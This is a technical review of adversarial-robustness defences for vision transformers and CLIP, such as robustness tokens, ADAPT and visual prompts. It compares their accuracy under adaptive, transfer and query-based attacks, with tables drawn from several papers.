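Extra attention to a patch pulls the output towards that patch's value. The output rises if the value is above it and falls if the value is below it, so an added token can reverse the direction of the change by moving the output from one side of the value to the other.

Suppose two patches have attention scores of 0 and values of 0.5 and −0.1, so the output is 0.2. An attacker who wants to lower the output should reduce attention to the first patch, because its value is above the output. The defender then adds the token with a score of 3 and a value of 1, which raises the output to 0.93. The first patch's value is now below the output, so the attacker should increase attention to it. An attacker who computes the gradient without the token therefore changes that patch's score in the wrong direction. PGD takes a full-sized step in that direction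 because it uses only the gradient's sign.

In the earlier example, where the hostile patch had a value of −1, the gradients with and without the token have the same sign but different sizes. At a score of 2, the undefended output is −0.76 with a slope of −0.21. It can't fall below −1, so the attacker has little left to gain. With the token, the output at the same score is 0.48 and the slope is −0.38. An attacker who keeps raising the score turns this output negative at about 3.05 and brings it down to −0.75 at a score of 5.

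With the same numbers, a token could give real protection. Without it, any score above 0 for the hostile patch turns the output negative, whereas with it the attacker needs a score of 3.05. If the limit on pixel changes allowed a score of at most 2.5, the token would still protect the model against an attacker who knew its exact value. So the algebra can't settle whether added tokens withstand an adaptive attack, and someone has to run one to find out.

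This takes very little work. The attacker replaces $f(x)$ by $f([r,x])$ in the PGD update and treats **r** as a constant:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f([r,x^t]),y))\big)$$

Each attack step runs the tokens and the image through the network together, then backpropagates to the pixels. To attack features instead of labels, the attacker minimises the cosine similarity between $f([r,x^t])$ and the clean features. The tokens barely lengthen the sequence, so the attack needs almost the same compute as before. In the published code for robustness tokens, the change would be to pass the attack function the model with its tokens attached.

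### Accuracy of 88%, then 1%

Eskandar and colleagues ran this attack on tokens trained on attacks computed against the frozen backbone without the tokens. They used ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with two existing training methods, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, which also rewards the model for making the same prediction on an image before and after the attack. They added the tokens either at the input (prompt tuning) or at every layer (prefix tuning). With prefix tuning, they also trained the layer that turns patches into vectors. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PGD took ten steps.

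| Tokens and training method | No attack | PGD, ignoring the tokens | FGSM, ignoring the tokens | PGD, with the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, adversarial training | 93.21 | 87.62 | 78.92 | 1.15 |
| Input, TRADES | 89.79 | 84.87 | 79.65 | 1.01 |
| Every layer, adversarial training | 94.84 | 90.30 | 82.49 | 3.04 |
| Every layer, TRADES | 92.64 | 89.65 | 85.93 | 3.17 |

In the first row, accuracy falls from 87.62% to 1.15% because the attacker takes the gradient of a different function. The model, its tokens and the kind of attack are the same in both cases.

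Model size makes little difference. With TRADES and tokens at every layer, the small ViT had 3.98% accuracy under the adaptive attack and the large one had 3.68%. Under the same attack, ViT-B had 5.54% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 9.04% on Imagenette. A third training method, MART, puts extra weight on images that the model gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, it gave 12.1% accuracy under attack, but only 52.28% on clean images.

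The non-adaptive scores were already suspiciously good. When Eskandar and colleagues adversarially trained all 86 million weights of ViT-B, the model reached 82.42% accuracy on clean images and 53.41% under PGD. The input tokens seemed to outperform it by 11 points on clean images and 34 points on attacked ones, with only a small fraction of the parameters trained. Adversarial training normally reduces clean accuracy somewhat, so a defence that avoids this loss and also looks more robust needs further checking. Robustness tokens also have little effect on clean accuracy, which is attractive for users but calls for the same check.

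### Why one step should not beat ten

FGSM does more damage than PGD in every row of the table. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it should do at least as much damage as FGSM's single step if the gradient is a good guide.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this as one of four warning signs of gradient obfuscation. The others are that attacks that don't use gradients beat attacks that do, that an attack free to change the image without limit still fails on some images, and that random guessing finds adversarial examples the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially.

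They distinguish three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example when the defence contains a rounding step with no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, and exploding or vanishing gradients come from very deep computations. Eskandar and colleagues put prompt-tuned tokens in the shattered group because the backbone's gradient is incorrect for the defended model.

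That label fits only loosely, because the defended model's own gradient is usable, and adaptive PGD uses it to reach 1.15%. Both FGSM and the ordinary PGD in the table used the backbone's gradient, so they were in effect transfer attacks from the backbone to the defended model. This probably explains their order. FGSM uses the backbone's gradient once, at the clean image, and moves every pixel by the full ε, while PGD spends ten steps fitting the perturbation to details of the backbone that the tokens have changed. Truly shattered gradients would force an attacker to find a workaround, but added tokens only require the attacker to differentiate the model with the tokens included.

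### An adaptive attack has to include the whole defence

Belousov and colleagues, a Geneva group that includes all three inventors of robustness tokens, have since tested a different defence, dithering, against adaptive attackers. They distinguish "oblivious" attackers from "informed" ones. Because dithering rounds pixel values, they used a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which rounds the image on the forward pass and ignores the rounding on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues had recommended it for preprocessing steps that leave an image looking much the same.

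With four-level dithering, the informed version of SIA cut the small DINOv2's accuracy from 55.4% to 45.9%. With three-level dithering followed by blur, it cut accuracy only from 79.6% to 77.3%, and Belousov and colleagues conclude that blur removes what is left of the attack. But their informed attack, as they describe it, rounds the image during the search but does not blur it. Blur is smooth and easy to differentiate, so an attacker who knew about it would include it. The 77.3% therefore measures robustness to an attack that accounts for the dithering but not the blur.

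Another of their results shows that an adaptive attack can easily be weaker than the attack it replaces. Ordinary SIA, which does no rounding, left the undefended model with 0.39% accuracy, while a version that rounded the image at every step left it with 91.61%. A low success rate for an "adaptive" attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness until the attacker has shown that the attack works on an undefended model. Schulhoff, Hayes and colleagues similarly argue that evaluators of language model defences should tune attacks to each defence and devote considerable resources to them.

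### Queries can get around secrecy

Pulfer and colleagues, who invented robustness tokens, could answer that all this assumes an attacker who has the tokens. In their conference poster, they claim better robustness only when the tokens are "kept secret". The question then is what an attacker can do without them.

Eskandar and colleagues tried two attacks of this kind on the version with tokens at every layer. AdaEA combines the gradients of several ordinary pre-trained models to make one perturbation that is meant to work on the target too. RayS uses no gradients, only the system's final decision for each image it submits. It picks a direction in which to change the image and measures how far it must go before the decision changes. It then reverses the direction for large blocks of pixels, and later for smaller ones, keeping each reversal that shortens the distance.

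| Model | Accuracy under AdaEA (%) | Accuracy under RayS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, adversarial training | 66.55 | 5.06 |
| Tokens, TRADES | 66.27 | 11.71 |
| All weights, TRADES | 61.73 | 56.78 |

The two attacks differ by five points against the fully trained model but by more than 50 against the tokens, where RayS does nearly as much damage as adaptive PGD, which left 3.04% and 3.17%. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that the tokens had learned to resist perturbations built from the gradients of ordinarily trained models. AdaEA also uses such gradients, but RayS builds its perturbations from the defended system's answers, and the tokens had not been trained against those.

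Hidden tokens can therefore stop most attacks carried over from public models and still fail against someone who can keep asking the system questions.

How much this matters depends on the product. A filter that accepts or blocks uploaded pictures reveals one decision per upload, and an attacker with many accounts can collect thousands. A company that scans its own archive and publishes nothing reveals none. In intermediate cases, a defender can limit the number of queries or look for long runs of nearly identical images. Those measures would also help an undefended backbone against RayS, but a transfer attack would still succeed against it. A sensible case for secret tokens is therefore limited to systems where outsiders get few answers and the main threat is an image prepared in advance on the public model.

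Pulfer and colleagues came close to testing whether keeping the tokens secret helps. They ran AutoAttack on the original DINOv2 models and then gave the resulting images to the defended ones, so Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, queried only models without tokens. Querying the defended models instead would have tested secrecy fairly, since the attacker could have done so without knowing the tokens.

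### How far the result carries over to robustness tokens

Robustness tokens are trained on images made by attacking the frozen backbone alone, which is the main feature that made Eskandar and colleagues' tokens fail. Their input-token version, the one most like robustness tokens, kept 1.15%. Robustness tokens also enter at the input, so the image still passes through the same vulnerable layers, which Eskandar and colleagues consider a weakness of prompt tuning in general.

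Several differences make the inference less than certain.

One difference is the loss. Eskandar and colleagues' tokens learned to produce the right label, using attacks computed from that label. The perturbation may contain a trace of the label that the tokens learned to use. This would inflate the non-adaptive score, and the gain would vanish under a new attack. Robustness tokens learn to reproduce hundreds of feature values from attacks that use no labels, so they can't have learned this shortcut. Matching whole feature vectors is also more demanding than choosing among ten classes.

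Eskandar and colleagues also trained for longer, making 20 passes over CIFAR-10 (roughly a million images), whereas Pulfer and colleagues used 1,600 images in total. Shorter training leaves less opportunity to specialise in one kind of attack, but also less to learn anything that would hold up against another.

The tests also use different backbones, datasets and limits on the perturbation. A classifier with 1,000 classes is easier to push into a wrong answer than one with ten, which favours the attacker. The strict 40-decibel limit in the robustness-token tests favours the defender, but the accuracy of plain DINOv2 still falls below 1% under it. To withstand an adaptive attack, the tokens would have to force the attacker to use a perturbation larger than that limit allows, as in the toy example with a maximum score of 2.5, but they are not trained to do this.

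An adaptive attack would probably remove most of the accuracy that robustness tokens recover, but it is much harder to guess whether 1% or 20% would be left. The results from query-based attacks are weaker evidence, because Eskandar and colleagues report RayS results only for models with tokens at every layer and a retrained patch embedding.

### Independent tests

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test that attacks robustness tokens with the tokens in place, or to have measured whether an attack built on one trained set of tokens also works on another.

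The only independent evaluation found for this report is *Building Trustworthy Vision Transformers*, a course project by three Yale undergraduates. Gani, Phanse and Srikanth adapted the original code, trained tokens for DINOv2 and attacked the backbone without the tokens. With ten tokens, accuracy under PGD was 30.2% for the small model, 45.2% for the base model and 60.4% for the large one. These figures are two to five points below those of Pulfer and colleagues. The original result seems to be reproducible, at least with much of the same code, but the project did not test attacks that take the tokens into account.

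Gani and colleagues fill two gaps in the original paper. First, they tested whether a developer can add tokens while keeping an existing head. Accuracy under attack fell by only two to four points (to 26.3%, 42.5% and 58.7%), and clean accuracy stayed within two points of the undefended model's. Second, they measured accuracy as well as feature similarity for different numbers of tokens in the base model. Accuracy was 42.3% with one token, 46.4% with five, 45.2% with ten and 46.6% with twenty.

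The data are weaker for Gani and colleagues' further claim, that robustness tokens hold up better than adversarial training as perturbations grow. They made FGSM images with ε up to 0.5, which is half the full brightness range and plainly visible. They kept only images that had changed the model's prediction, yet their undefended baseline classified about 30% of the images correctly. The attack also became less successful as ε grew, which they acknowledge they can't fully explain. An error in how they built or scored the images could produce both results, so the comparison is weak evidence for the claim.

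### Could an attacker train substitute tokens?

Pulfer and colleagues concede that their tokens are so quick to train that an attacker could train a set and use it to compute better gradients. Gani and colleagues' results suggest that this may take even less compute than the original paper implies, since they stopped after at most 100 steps instead of 200. Pulfer and colleagues think the defender has an advantage because the number of tokens, their values and their layers are secret.

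The attacker's tokens would certainly have different values from the defender's. Tokens start as random numbers and change little during training, and two random vectors with 768 entries, as in the base model, are almost perpendicular. Comparing the values alone would therefore show no similarity between the two sets.

But an attacker needs only a set of tokens that makes the model react to pixel changes in a similar way to the defender's set. There is some reason to expect that a set the attacker trains will do this, because both sets are trained towards the same target and the two defended models share every backbone weight. A feature similarity of 0.92, the average for the base model under attack, corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees from the clean features. If both sets reach 0.92 on the same image, their outputs are at most 46 degrees apart, a similarity of at least 0.69.

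However, the calculation concerns images that attack the plain backbone. It doesn't establish that the two models have similar gradients, or that they agree on an image built against one of them. Plain DINOv2 and its defended version also share every weight, yet many attacks on the plain model fail on the defended one. But the defender's tokens were trained specifically to resist those attacks, and not attacks on a copy with different tokens.

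Keeping the settings secret helps only if a nearly correct guess is useless to the attacker. If all reasonable token sets produce similar gradients, the attacker can use any of them, however many there are. The number of tokens looks like a poor secret, since one token protects the base model almost as well as twenty. The choice of layer might be a better one, but Pulfer and colleagues tested tokens only at the input, so a defender who inserts them at another layer has no evidence that they work there.

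An attacker can also prepare for many possibilities at once. Athalye and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how a randomised defence draws its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw. Secret tokens fit that description well, because the training method is public and only the outcome is hidden. The standard answer is Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over many draws. With *M* substitute sets $r_1,\dots,r_M$, the attacker would solve

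$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(f([r_m,x+\delta]),\,y\big)$$

The token sets can differ in their starting values, number of tokens and layers. Training ten sets with the original settings would take about 62,000 gradient computations, and the attacker could reuse the sets for every image. After that, each attack would take ten times as much computation as ordinary PGD. Drawing fresh tokens for every query wouldn't necessarily help the defender, since the method is meant for defences that change from one query to the next.

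A researcher could settle most of this by training perhaps a dozen sets of tokens from different random starts, building attacks on each set and on averages of several, and testing those attacks on the sets left out. If the base model still classified about half of the attacked images correctly, as it does now against attacks on the plain backbone, keeping the tokens secret would be protecting the model. Accuracy near zero would mean that anyone with the public backbone and a single graphics card could train substitute tokens good enough to defeat the defence. Pulfer and colleagues have published their code, so the work would take days at most.

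## Training image-model tokens against adaptive attacks

If tokens fail because their training never included an attack on the defended model, the obvious remedy is to include one. Eskandar and colleagues do this in ADAPT (adaptive adversarial prompt tuning), which computes every training attack with the current tokens in place. The resulting tokens keep some accuracy under adaptive attack, though much less than a fully retrained model does, and clean accuracy falls considerably. (An unrelated method for image-text models, from *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026), has the same name.)

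### The training step

Let $f_r$ be the frozen backbone with tokens *r* inserted, either at the input or at every layer, and a classification head on top. For each batch of images, ADAPT does the following:

1. Run PGD on $f_r$, with the tokens at their current values, to get an attacked version *x′* of each image *x*.
2. Run $f_r$ on the clean images and on the attacked ones.
3. Adjust the tokens to reduce a clean loss plus an adversarial loss.

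The next batch faces a new attack, built against the updated tokens. The attack is the adaptive PGD of the previous section, which here maximises the cross-entropy (CE), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label *y*. Eskandar and colleagues tried two forms of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f_r(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_r(x'),y\big)$$

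$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f_r(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_r(x'),f_r(x)\big)$$

λ sets the weight of the adversarial term. The cross-entropy form of this term penalises the model for giving the correct label a low probability on the attacked image. The KL form uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to penalise any change in the model's prediction under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. A model can partly reduce this penalty by becoming less confident in all its predictions, which may be why the KL form usually gives lower clean accuracy.

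Tokens trained with TRADES had 3.17% accuracy under adaptive PGD. The KL form closely resembles TRADES; the main difference is that the attacker's gradient now passes through the tokens.

In the version of ADAPT with the best results, Eskandar and colleagues put tokens at every layer and also trained the head and the patch embedding, the layer that turns patches into vectors. This version trains about 820,000 parameters, compared with 86 million in the whole ViT-B, but it still takes longer to train. ADAPT took 18 hours for 20 passes over CIFAR-10 on one V100 graphics card, while adversarial training of all the weights took 11 hours for 40 passes, or 13 hours with TRADES.

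### How much accuracy survives

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The three token models have the same trained parts and differ only in how Eskandar and colleagues trained them.

| Model | No attack | Adaptive PGD | AutoAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, ordinary adversarial training | 94.84 | 3.04 | 1.70 | 5.06 |
| Tokens, ADAPT with cross-entropy | 79.05 | 38.27 | 19.90 | 43.05 |
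| Tokens, ADAPT with KL | 68.43 | 40.21 | 18.05 | 40.09 |
| All weights, TRADES | 84.02 | 54.19 | 36.48 | 56.78 |

The RayS attack, which uses only the system's decisions, does much less damage to ADAPT than to the earlier tokens. With cross-entropy, RayS is also weaker than adaptive PGD, as expected when the gradients are informative. Gradient obfuscation therefore no longer seems to explain most of the result.

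Despite the gain, switching to ADAPT would lower accuracy for a defender worried only about attacks prepared on public models. Under the transfer attack AdaEA, the ADAPT tokens with cross-entropy kept 58.21% accuracy, compared with 66.55% for the ordinary ones. The defender would lose eight points of robust accuracy and sixteen points of clean accuracy.

Eskandar and colleagues describe ADAPT's robust accuracy of about 40% as competitive with full fine-tuning. The cross-entropy version reaches 71% of the TRADES model's accuracy under PGD, but only 55% of it under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the more thorough test, so its figure of 20% is a better estimate of ADAPT's robustness than 40%.

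Even the AutoAttack scores warrant some caution. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack is about 18 points for both the cross-entropy version and the fully trained TRADES model. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, the gap for an adversarially trained ViT-B was only 2.44 points, from 43.60% under 20-step PGD to 41.16% under AutoAttack. The tokens are probably not the main cause of the larger gap, since the TRADES model has it too.

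The results on two other datasets are stranger:

| Model | CIFAR-100: clean / PGD / AutoAttack | Imagenette: clean / PGD / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, MART | 29.29 / 6.59 / 8.50 | 44.20 / 17.35 / 19.36 |
| Tokens, ADAPT with cross-entropy | 60.20 / 22.15 / 7.92 | 59.95 / 31.34 / 13.81 |
| Tokens, ADAPT with KL | 50.63 / 21.77 / 5.94 | 63.16 / 37.61 / 10.96 |
| All weights, TRADES | 65.50 / 32.89 / 9.99 | 82.40 / 53.40 / 16.33 |

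Under AutoAttack, ADAPT does worse than tokens trained with MART, a method whose attacks did not take the tokens into account. But MART's AutoAttack scores are higher than its PGD scores, which shouldn't happen because an image passes AutoAttack only if it withstands two stronger versions of PGD. Eskandar and colleagues don't discuss this. A small reversal could come from a different sample of test images or from AutoAttack not working properly on these models. Until someone repeats the test, the PGD scores are the stronger evidence that ADAPT improves on earlier training methods, and the AutoAttack scores suggest that the improvement is smaller than the PGD scores indicate.

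Larger backbones help only a little. With the KL form, accuracy under adaptive PGD on CIFAR-10 was 36.10% for the small ViT, 40.21% for the base model and 41.16% for the large one. Training all the weights with TRADES gave 51.71%, 54.19% and 54.67%. In language models, prompt tuning caught up with full fine-tuning as the models grew, but here the large model is still more than 13 points behind.

### Where the robustness comes from

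Eskandar and colleagues also trained versions of ADAPT with fewer parts. These are the results for the cross-entropy form on CIFAR-10:

| Trained parts, besides the head | Trained numbers | No attack (%) | Adaptive PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the input | 19,000 | 44.72 | 15.24 |
| Tokens at every layer | 230,000 | 67.45 | 26.75 |
| Tokens at the input, patch embedding | 600,000 | 67.80 | 29.44 |
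| Tokens at every layer, patch embedding | 820,000 | 79.05 | 38.27 |

Adding tokens only at the input is a poor defence. It halves accuracy on clean images, and the model classifies fewer than one in six attacked images correctly, compared with one in ten for random guessing.

Retraining the patch embedding helps slightly more than extending the tokens from the input to every layer. But the patch embedding is part of the backbone, and its weights make up about 590,000 of the 820,000 trained parameters. The best version of ADAPT therefore combines added tokens with conventional fine-tuning, and 26.75% (29.25% with the KL form) is the fairer figure for tokens alone. Eskandar and colleagues don't report a version that trains the patch embedding without tokens, so their results don't show how much the tokens add to it.

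A little algebra shows why the patch embedding matters so much. It is a linear map *E*, so an attacked image enters the network as

$$E(x+\delta)=Ex+E\delta$$

Added tokens don't appear in this equation. Whatever their values, the perturbation *E*δ arrives at the first layer at full strength, and only a change to *E* can shrink it. Tokens can act on it once attention begins. Suppose a token takes the same share *s* of the attention on the clean image and on the attacked one. The formula from the start of this report then gives

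$$o^{\text{new}}(x+\delta)-o^{\text{new}}(x)=(1-s)\big(o(x+\delta)-o(x)\big)$$

If the token takes a share *s* of the attention, it multiplies the attack's effect on the attention output by 1 − *s*. It also shrinks the differences between clean images by the same factor, including those the classifier uses to tell a cat from a dog. To weaken the attack more than it weakens these differences, the token has to take a larger share when the image has been attacked, and an adaptive attacker will look for perturbations that avoid triggering this increase.

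Adding tokens at every layer can repeat the effect many times, but it also adds far more values to train. To separate the two explanations, Eskandar and colleagues fixed the total at 96 tokens and spread them evenly over the first one, two, four, six, eight or all twelve layers. Accuracy under adaptive PGD was 18.34% with all 96 at the input, rose to 21.07% with two layers and 24.83% with four, and then levelled off at around 25%. Clean accuracy rose from 27.33% to about 40%. Position therefore matters even with the same number of trained values, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the first four layers. This fits the idea that tokens work best where the perturbation has not yet spread through the network.

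These results are also relevant to robustness tokens, which enter only at the input. Robustness tokens could be trained adaptively by computing each attack with the tokens in the sequence. But their loss of clean accuracy, which is small enough to make them attractive, would probably grow, because the tokens would disturb clean features, as ADAPT's input tokens evidently do. If the invariance term prevented this, the tokens could probably do little to counteract the attack.

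### A single pixel pattern is also too weak

An earlier attempt to defend a frozen model by changing its input ran into the same difficulty. *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022) trained a visual prompt, a pattern of pixels that the defender adds to every image. The loss had the same two terms as ADAPT's cross-entropy form, and the training attack took the pattern into account. The model was ResNet18, a convolutional network, so it had no tokens.

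On CIFAR-10, one universal pattern raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0 to 16.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.92% to 27.75%. Adding 96 tokens at the input of a ViT gave similar figures (18.34% and 27.33%), although the networks and the added inputs are quite different. Chen and colleagues concluded that a pattern shared by all images lacks the capacity to counter perturbations tailored to each image.

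They then trained one pattern for each class. The defender doesn't know the class in advance, so the system tries every pattern and picks the class *i* that gets the highest score under its own pattern:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i f_i\big(x+\delta^{(i)}\big)$$

When the pattern for each class was trained separately, accuracy was even lower than with the universal pattern (19.69% on clean images and 13.91% under PGD). The "cat" pattern made the model answer "cat" even for pictures of dogs and lorries. Chen and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a model to give a chosen answer. They added three terms to the loss. The first rewards choosing the right pattern, the second penalises a pattern that pulls images of other classes towards its own, and the third requires the correct class to score higher under its own pattern than under any other. With all three, accuracy was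 57.57% on clean images and 34.75% under PGD. The second term was the most effective on its own, with accuracies of 40.01% and 25.40%.

Class-wise prompts roughly double both scores but require evaluating one pattern per class, so a thousand classes would need a thousand evaluations. With ten classes, Chen and colleagues measured an inference time 1.4 times that of the plain model. They describe the test images as adversarial "against the victim model" but don't say whether the attacker's gradient passed through the patterns and the selection rule. If it didn't, the 34.75% figure overstates robustness to an adaptive attack.

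### One token is enough if the weights cooperate

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) showed that a few hundred numbers at the input can control a network's robustness, provided that the rest of the network has been trained to respond to them.

They trained a ViT-B from scratch on ImageNet with two class tokens. Clean images always came with one token and attacked images with the other, while all the remaining weights were shared. With ψ for the shared weights and φ for a class token, the loss was

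$$\alpha L\big(f(x;\psi,\phi_{\text{clean}}),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta;\psi,\phi_{\text{adv}}),y\big)$$

The network's classifier averaged the patch outputs and did not use the class token's output, so the class token could affect the answer only by influencing the patches, as an added token does. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent, with α = 0.5, a limit of 4/255 and 40 steps of PGD for the test.

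| Training | Token in use | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | shared | 82.64 | 0 |
| Attacked images only | shared | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both | shared | 82.37 | 0 |
| Both | clean | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Both | adversarial | 77.69 | 49.87 |

The last two rows are for the same network, and swapping one vector of 768 numbers raises its robust accuracy from nearly zero to 50%. With α = 0.4, the network using the adversarial token kept 49.55% accuracy under AutoAttack combined with another strong attack, so misleading gradients don't explain the gain. The network trained only on attacked images kept 54.15%.

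A defender can also mix the two tokens, $\beta\phi_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)\phi_{\text{adv}}$, and adjust $\beta$ to trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy without retraining. Mixing the weights of two separately trained networks in this way ruined both kinds of accuracy.

This defence takes a lot of compute because it trains all 86 million weights on attacked images. However, Rebuffi and colleagues found that two attack steps per image worked almost as well as five (49.87% against 50.27%), whereas two methods that use a single step produced no robustness. For added-token defences, the finding mainly helps explain why ADAPT's input tokens perform poorly. One token can select robust behaviour that the weights already contain, so the problem is probably less the tokens' small number of parameters than the limits of the frozen backbone.

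### How far a frozen backbone limits the tokens

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* by training the same kind of tokens on an ordinary ViT-B backbone and on a robust one, with ten tokens at each layer. As in ADAPT, they computed the training attacks with the tokens in place. The robust backbone had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The table shows percentage accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, a set of photographs in about 250 categories.

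| Trained parts | CIFAR-10, ordinary backbone | CIFAR-10, robust backbone | Caltech256, ordinary backbone | Caltech256, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.21 | 35.81 | 0.50 | 48.22 |
| Tokens at every layer, head | 31.40 | 54.25 | 9.89 | 46.79 |
| All weights | 50.45 | 51.62 | 25.91 | 36.68 |

On the ordinary backbone, tokens provide some robustness, which a head can't, but far less than full fine-tuning. The 31.40% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 26.75% and 29.25% that Eskandar and colleagues obtained with tokens at every layer and an unchanged patch embedding. Two groups have therefore independently obtained around 30% under PGD with this kind of defence. On Caltech256, which has many more classes and only 57 training images for each, the tokens barely reach 10%.

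On the robust backbone, the same tokens beat full fine-tuning on both datasets. They also keep good clean accuracy, with 88.64% on CIFAR-10 against 68.61% on the ordinary backbone. More pre-training data did not make up for the lack of robust pre-training. With CLIP, which was pre-trained on a far larger dataset, tokens reached only 24.87% under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 4.86% on Caltech256.

Tokens can also make a robust backbone much less robust. When Hua and colleagues trained tokens on clean images only, accuracy under PGD was 10.22% on CIFAR-10 and 8.96% on Caltech256. When they trained a head the same way, which leaves the features unchanged, accuracy was 19.87% and 32.72%. Tokens change the features even before training. Even a token of zeros takes some of the attention, because its score of 0 adds $e^0=1$ to the softmax denominator. LoRA's matrices, by contrast, can start at values that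 leave the network unchanged. On Caltech256, the best defence in the table is the robust backbone with a new head and no tokens.

*Exploring Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence for pixel prompts. Prompts trained on clean images over robust backbones inherited some robustness, while prompts over an ordinary one had none. This evidence is weaker, because the study attacked only with single-step FGSM and counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack. A small ViT with a robust backbone classified just 11.25% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, and 50.22% of those survived the attack, so about 6% of all images were classified correctly both before and after it. With an ordinary backbone, clean accuracy was 34.19%. Accuracy was low partly because these models have no new head and reuse the backbone's ImageNet classes as stand-ins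 for the new ones. Adversarial training of the prompts had mixed results. With a robust ResNet50, it raised the share of correctly classified flower images that survived the attack from 34.36% to 53.27%, but it slightly lowered the share for pets and took about six times as long as standard training.

A robust backbone largely solves the problem for tokens, but it requires the adversarial pre-training that tokens were supposed to avoid. That training needs to be done only once for each backbone, and Hua and colleagues downloaded theirs already trained from a public benchmark. Developers who want a model that is available only in an ordinary version, such as DINOv2, can't do the same.

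Defenders who are willing to change some weights may have a better option than tokens. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* starts from an ordinary ViT-B, measures which weights receive the largest gradients during adversarial training, and trains only those. With 1% of the weights selected, fewer than a million parameters, the model reached 81.51% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 43.71% under 20-step PGD and 40.82% under AutoAttack. Training every weight gave 85.04%, 43.60% and 41.16% on the same measures. The choice of weights was crucial, since training a random 5% gave only 11.92% under PGD.

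ADAPT trains about as many parameters and keeps 19.90% accuracy under AutoAttack. The two experiments differ in image size, training length and other settings, so the twofold difference in their results is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that training only a few parameters doesn't prevent robustness when they can be anywhere in the network. Sparse changes also take little more storage than tokens. Tokens let many tasks share one unmodified backbone, but ADAPT loses part of that advantage because it retrains the patch embedding.

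## Learned prompts for image-text models

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million images and their captions, has one encoder for images and another for text, so a defender can add tokens on either side. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns the sentence for class *c* into a vector $t_c$, and the image encoder turns the photograph *x* into a vector $z(x)$. The more closely the two point in the same direction, the more probable the class:

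$$p_c(x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(z(x),t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z(x),t_k)/\tau)}$$

The constant τ is usually 0.01, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in the class probabilities. Developers can add a class just by writing a new sentence, which lets them use CLIP on tasks that its training didn't cover (zero-shot classification). Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors and keeps the class name.

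### How text tokens can matter when only the image changes

When the text vectors have equal length, CLIP chooses between "dog" and "cat" by the sign of $z\cdot(t_{\text{dog}}-t_{\text{cat}})$, where $z$ is the image vector. An attack on the image moves $z$, but the harm this does depends on the direction of $t_{\text{dog}}-t_{\text{cat}}$, which the prompt controls.

Suppose *z* has two entries, one for shape and one for texture. A dog image scores 1 on both, and an attacker can lower the shape entry by 0.5 and the texture entry by 2. If the "dog" text vector minus the "cat" text vector is (1, 1), the clean score is 2 and the attack lowers it to −0.5, so the model picks "cat". A prompt that changes the difference to (1, 0.2) gives a clean score of 1.2 and an attacked score of 0.3, so the model still picks "dog". But if the attacker could move both entries by 2, no choice of text vectors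 would help. Text tokens change how much each image feature counts, which helps only if some features are hard to attack.

An ordinary CLIP encoder seems to have almost no adversarial robustness. In *NAP-Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested their earlier method, AdvPT, which trains text tokens to match the vectors of attacked images. The training attack changes the image features as much as it can and ignores the text. On 11 datasets, with the mid-sized ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, AdvPT raised average clean accuracy from 65.3% to 73.9%. When the attacker had access to the learned text prompt, accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of only 1/255 was 0.1%, compared with 0.0% for plain CLIP. The attack moved the image features by an average distance of 8.63 with AdvPT and 8.67 without it.

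The text vectors act as the weights of a classification head, so this result is consistent with Hua and colleagues' finding that a new head on an ordinary backbone has near-zero robustness.

Text tokens do much better on an encoder that has already had adversarial training. *Learning What Not to Learn* starts from TeCoA, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images, and trains 16 text tokens with a method called APT. The attacks in training and testing both use the learned prompt. For the classes in the training data, APT raised average accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 14.62% to 27.40%, and clean accuracy from 44.51% to 58.62%. Text tokens also add no computation per query, because the defender can compute the text vectors once and store them. Classifying an image took 1.70 milliseconds.

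APT's result with OpenCLIP is hard to reconcile with this account: it kept 35.40% at 4/255. The paper describes OpenCLIP only as pre-trained on LAION2B, a public collection of captioned images. If that encoder had no adversarial training, this figure conflicts with AdvPT's 0.1% at a quarter of the perturbation size.

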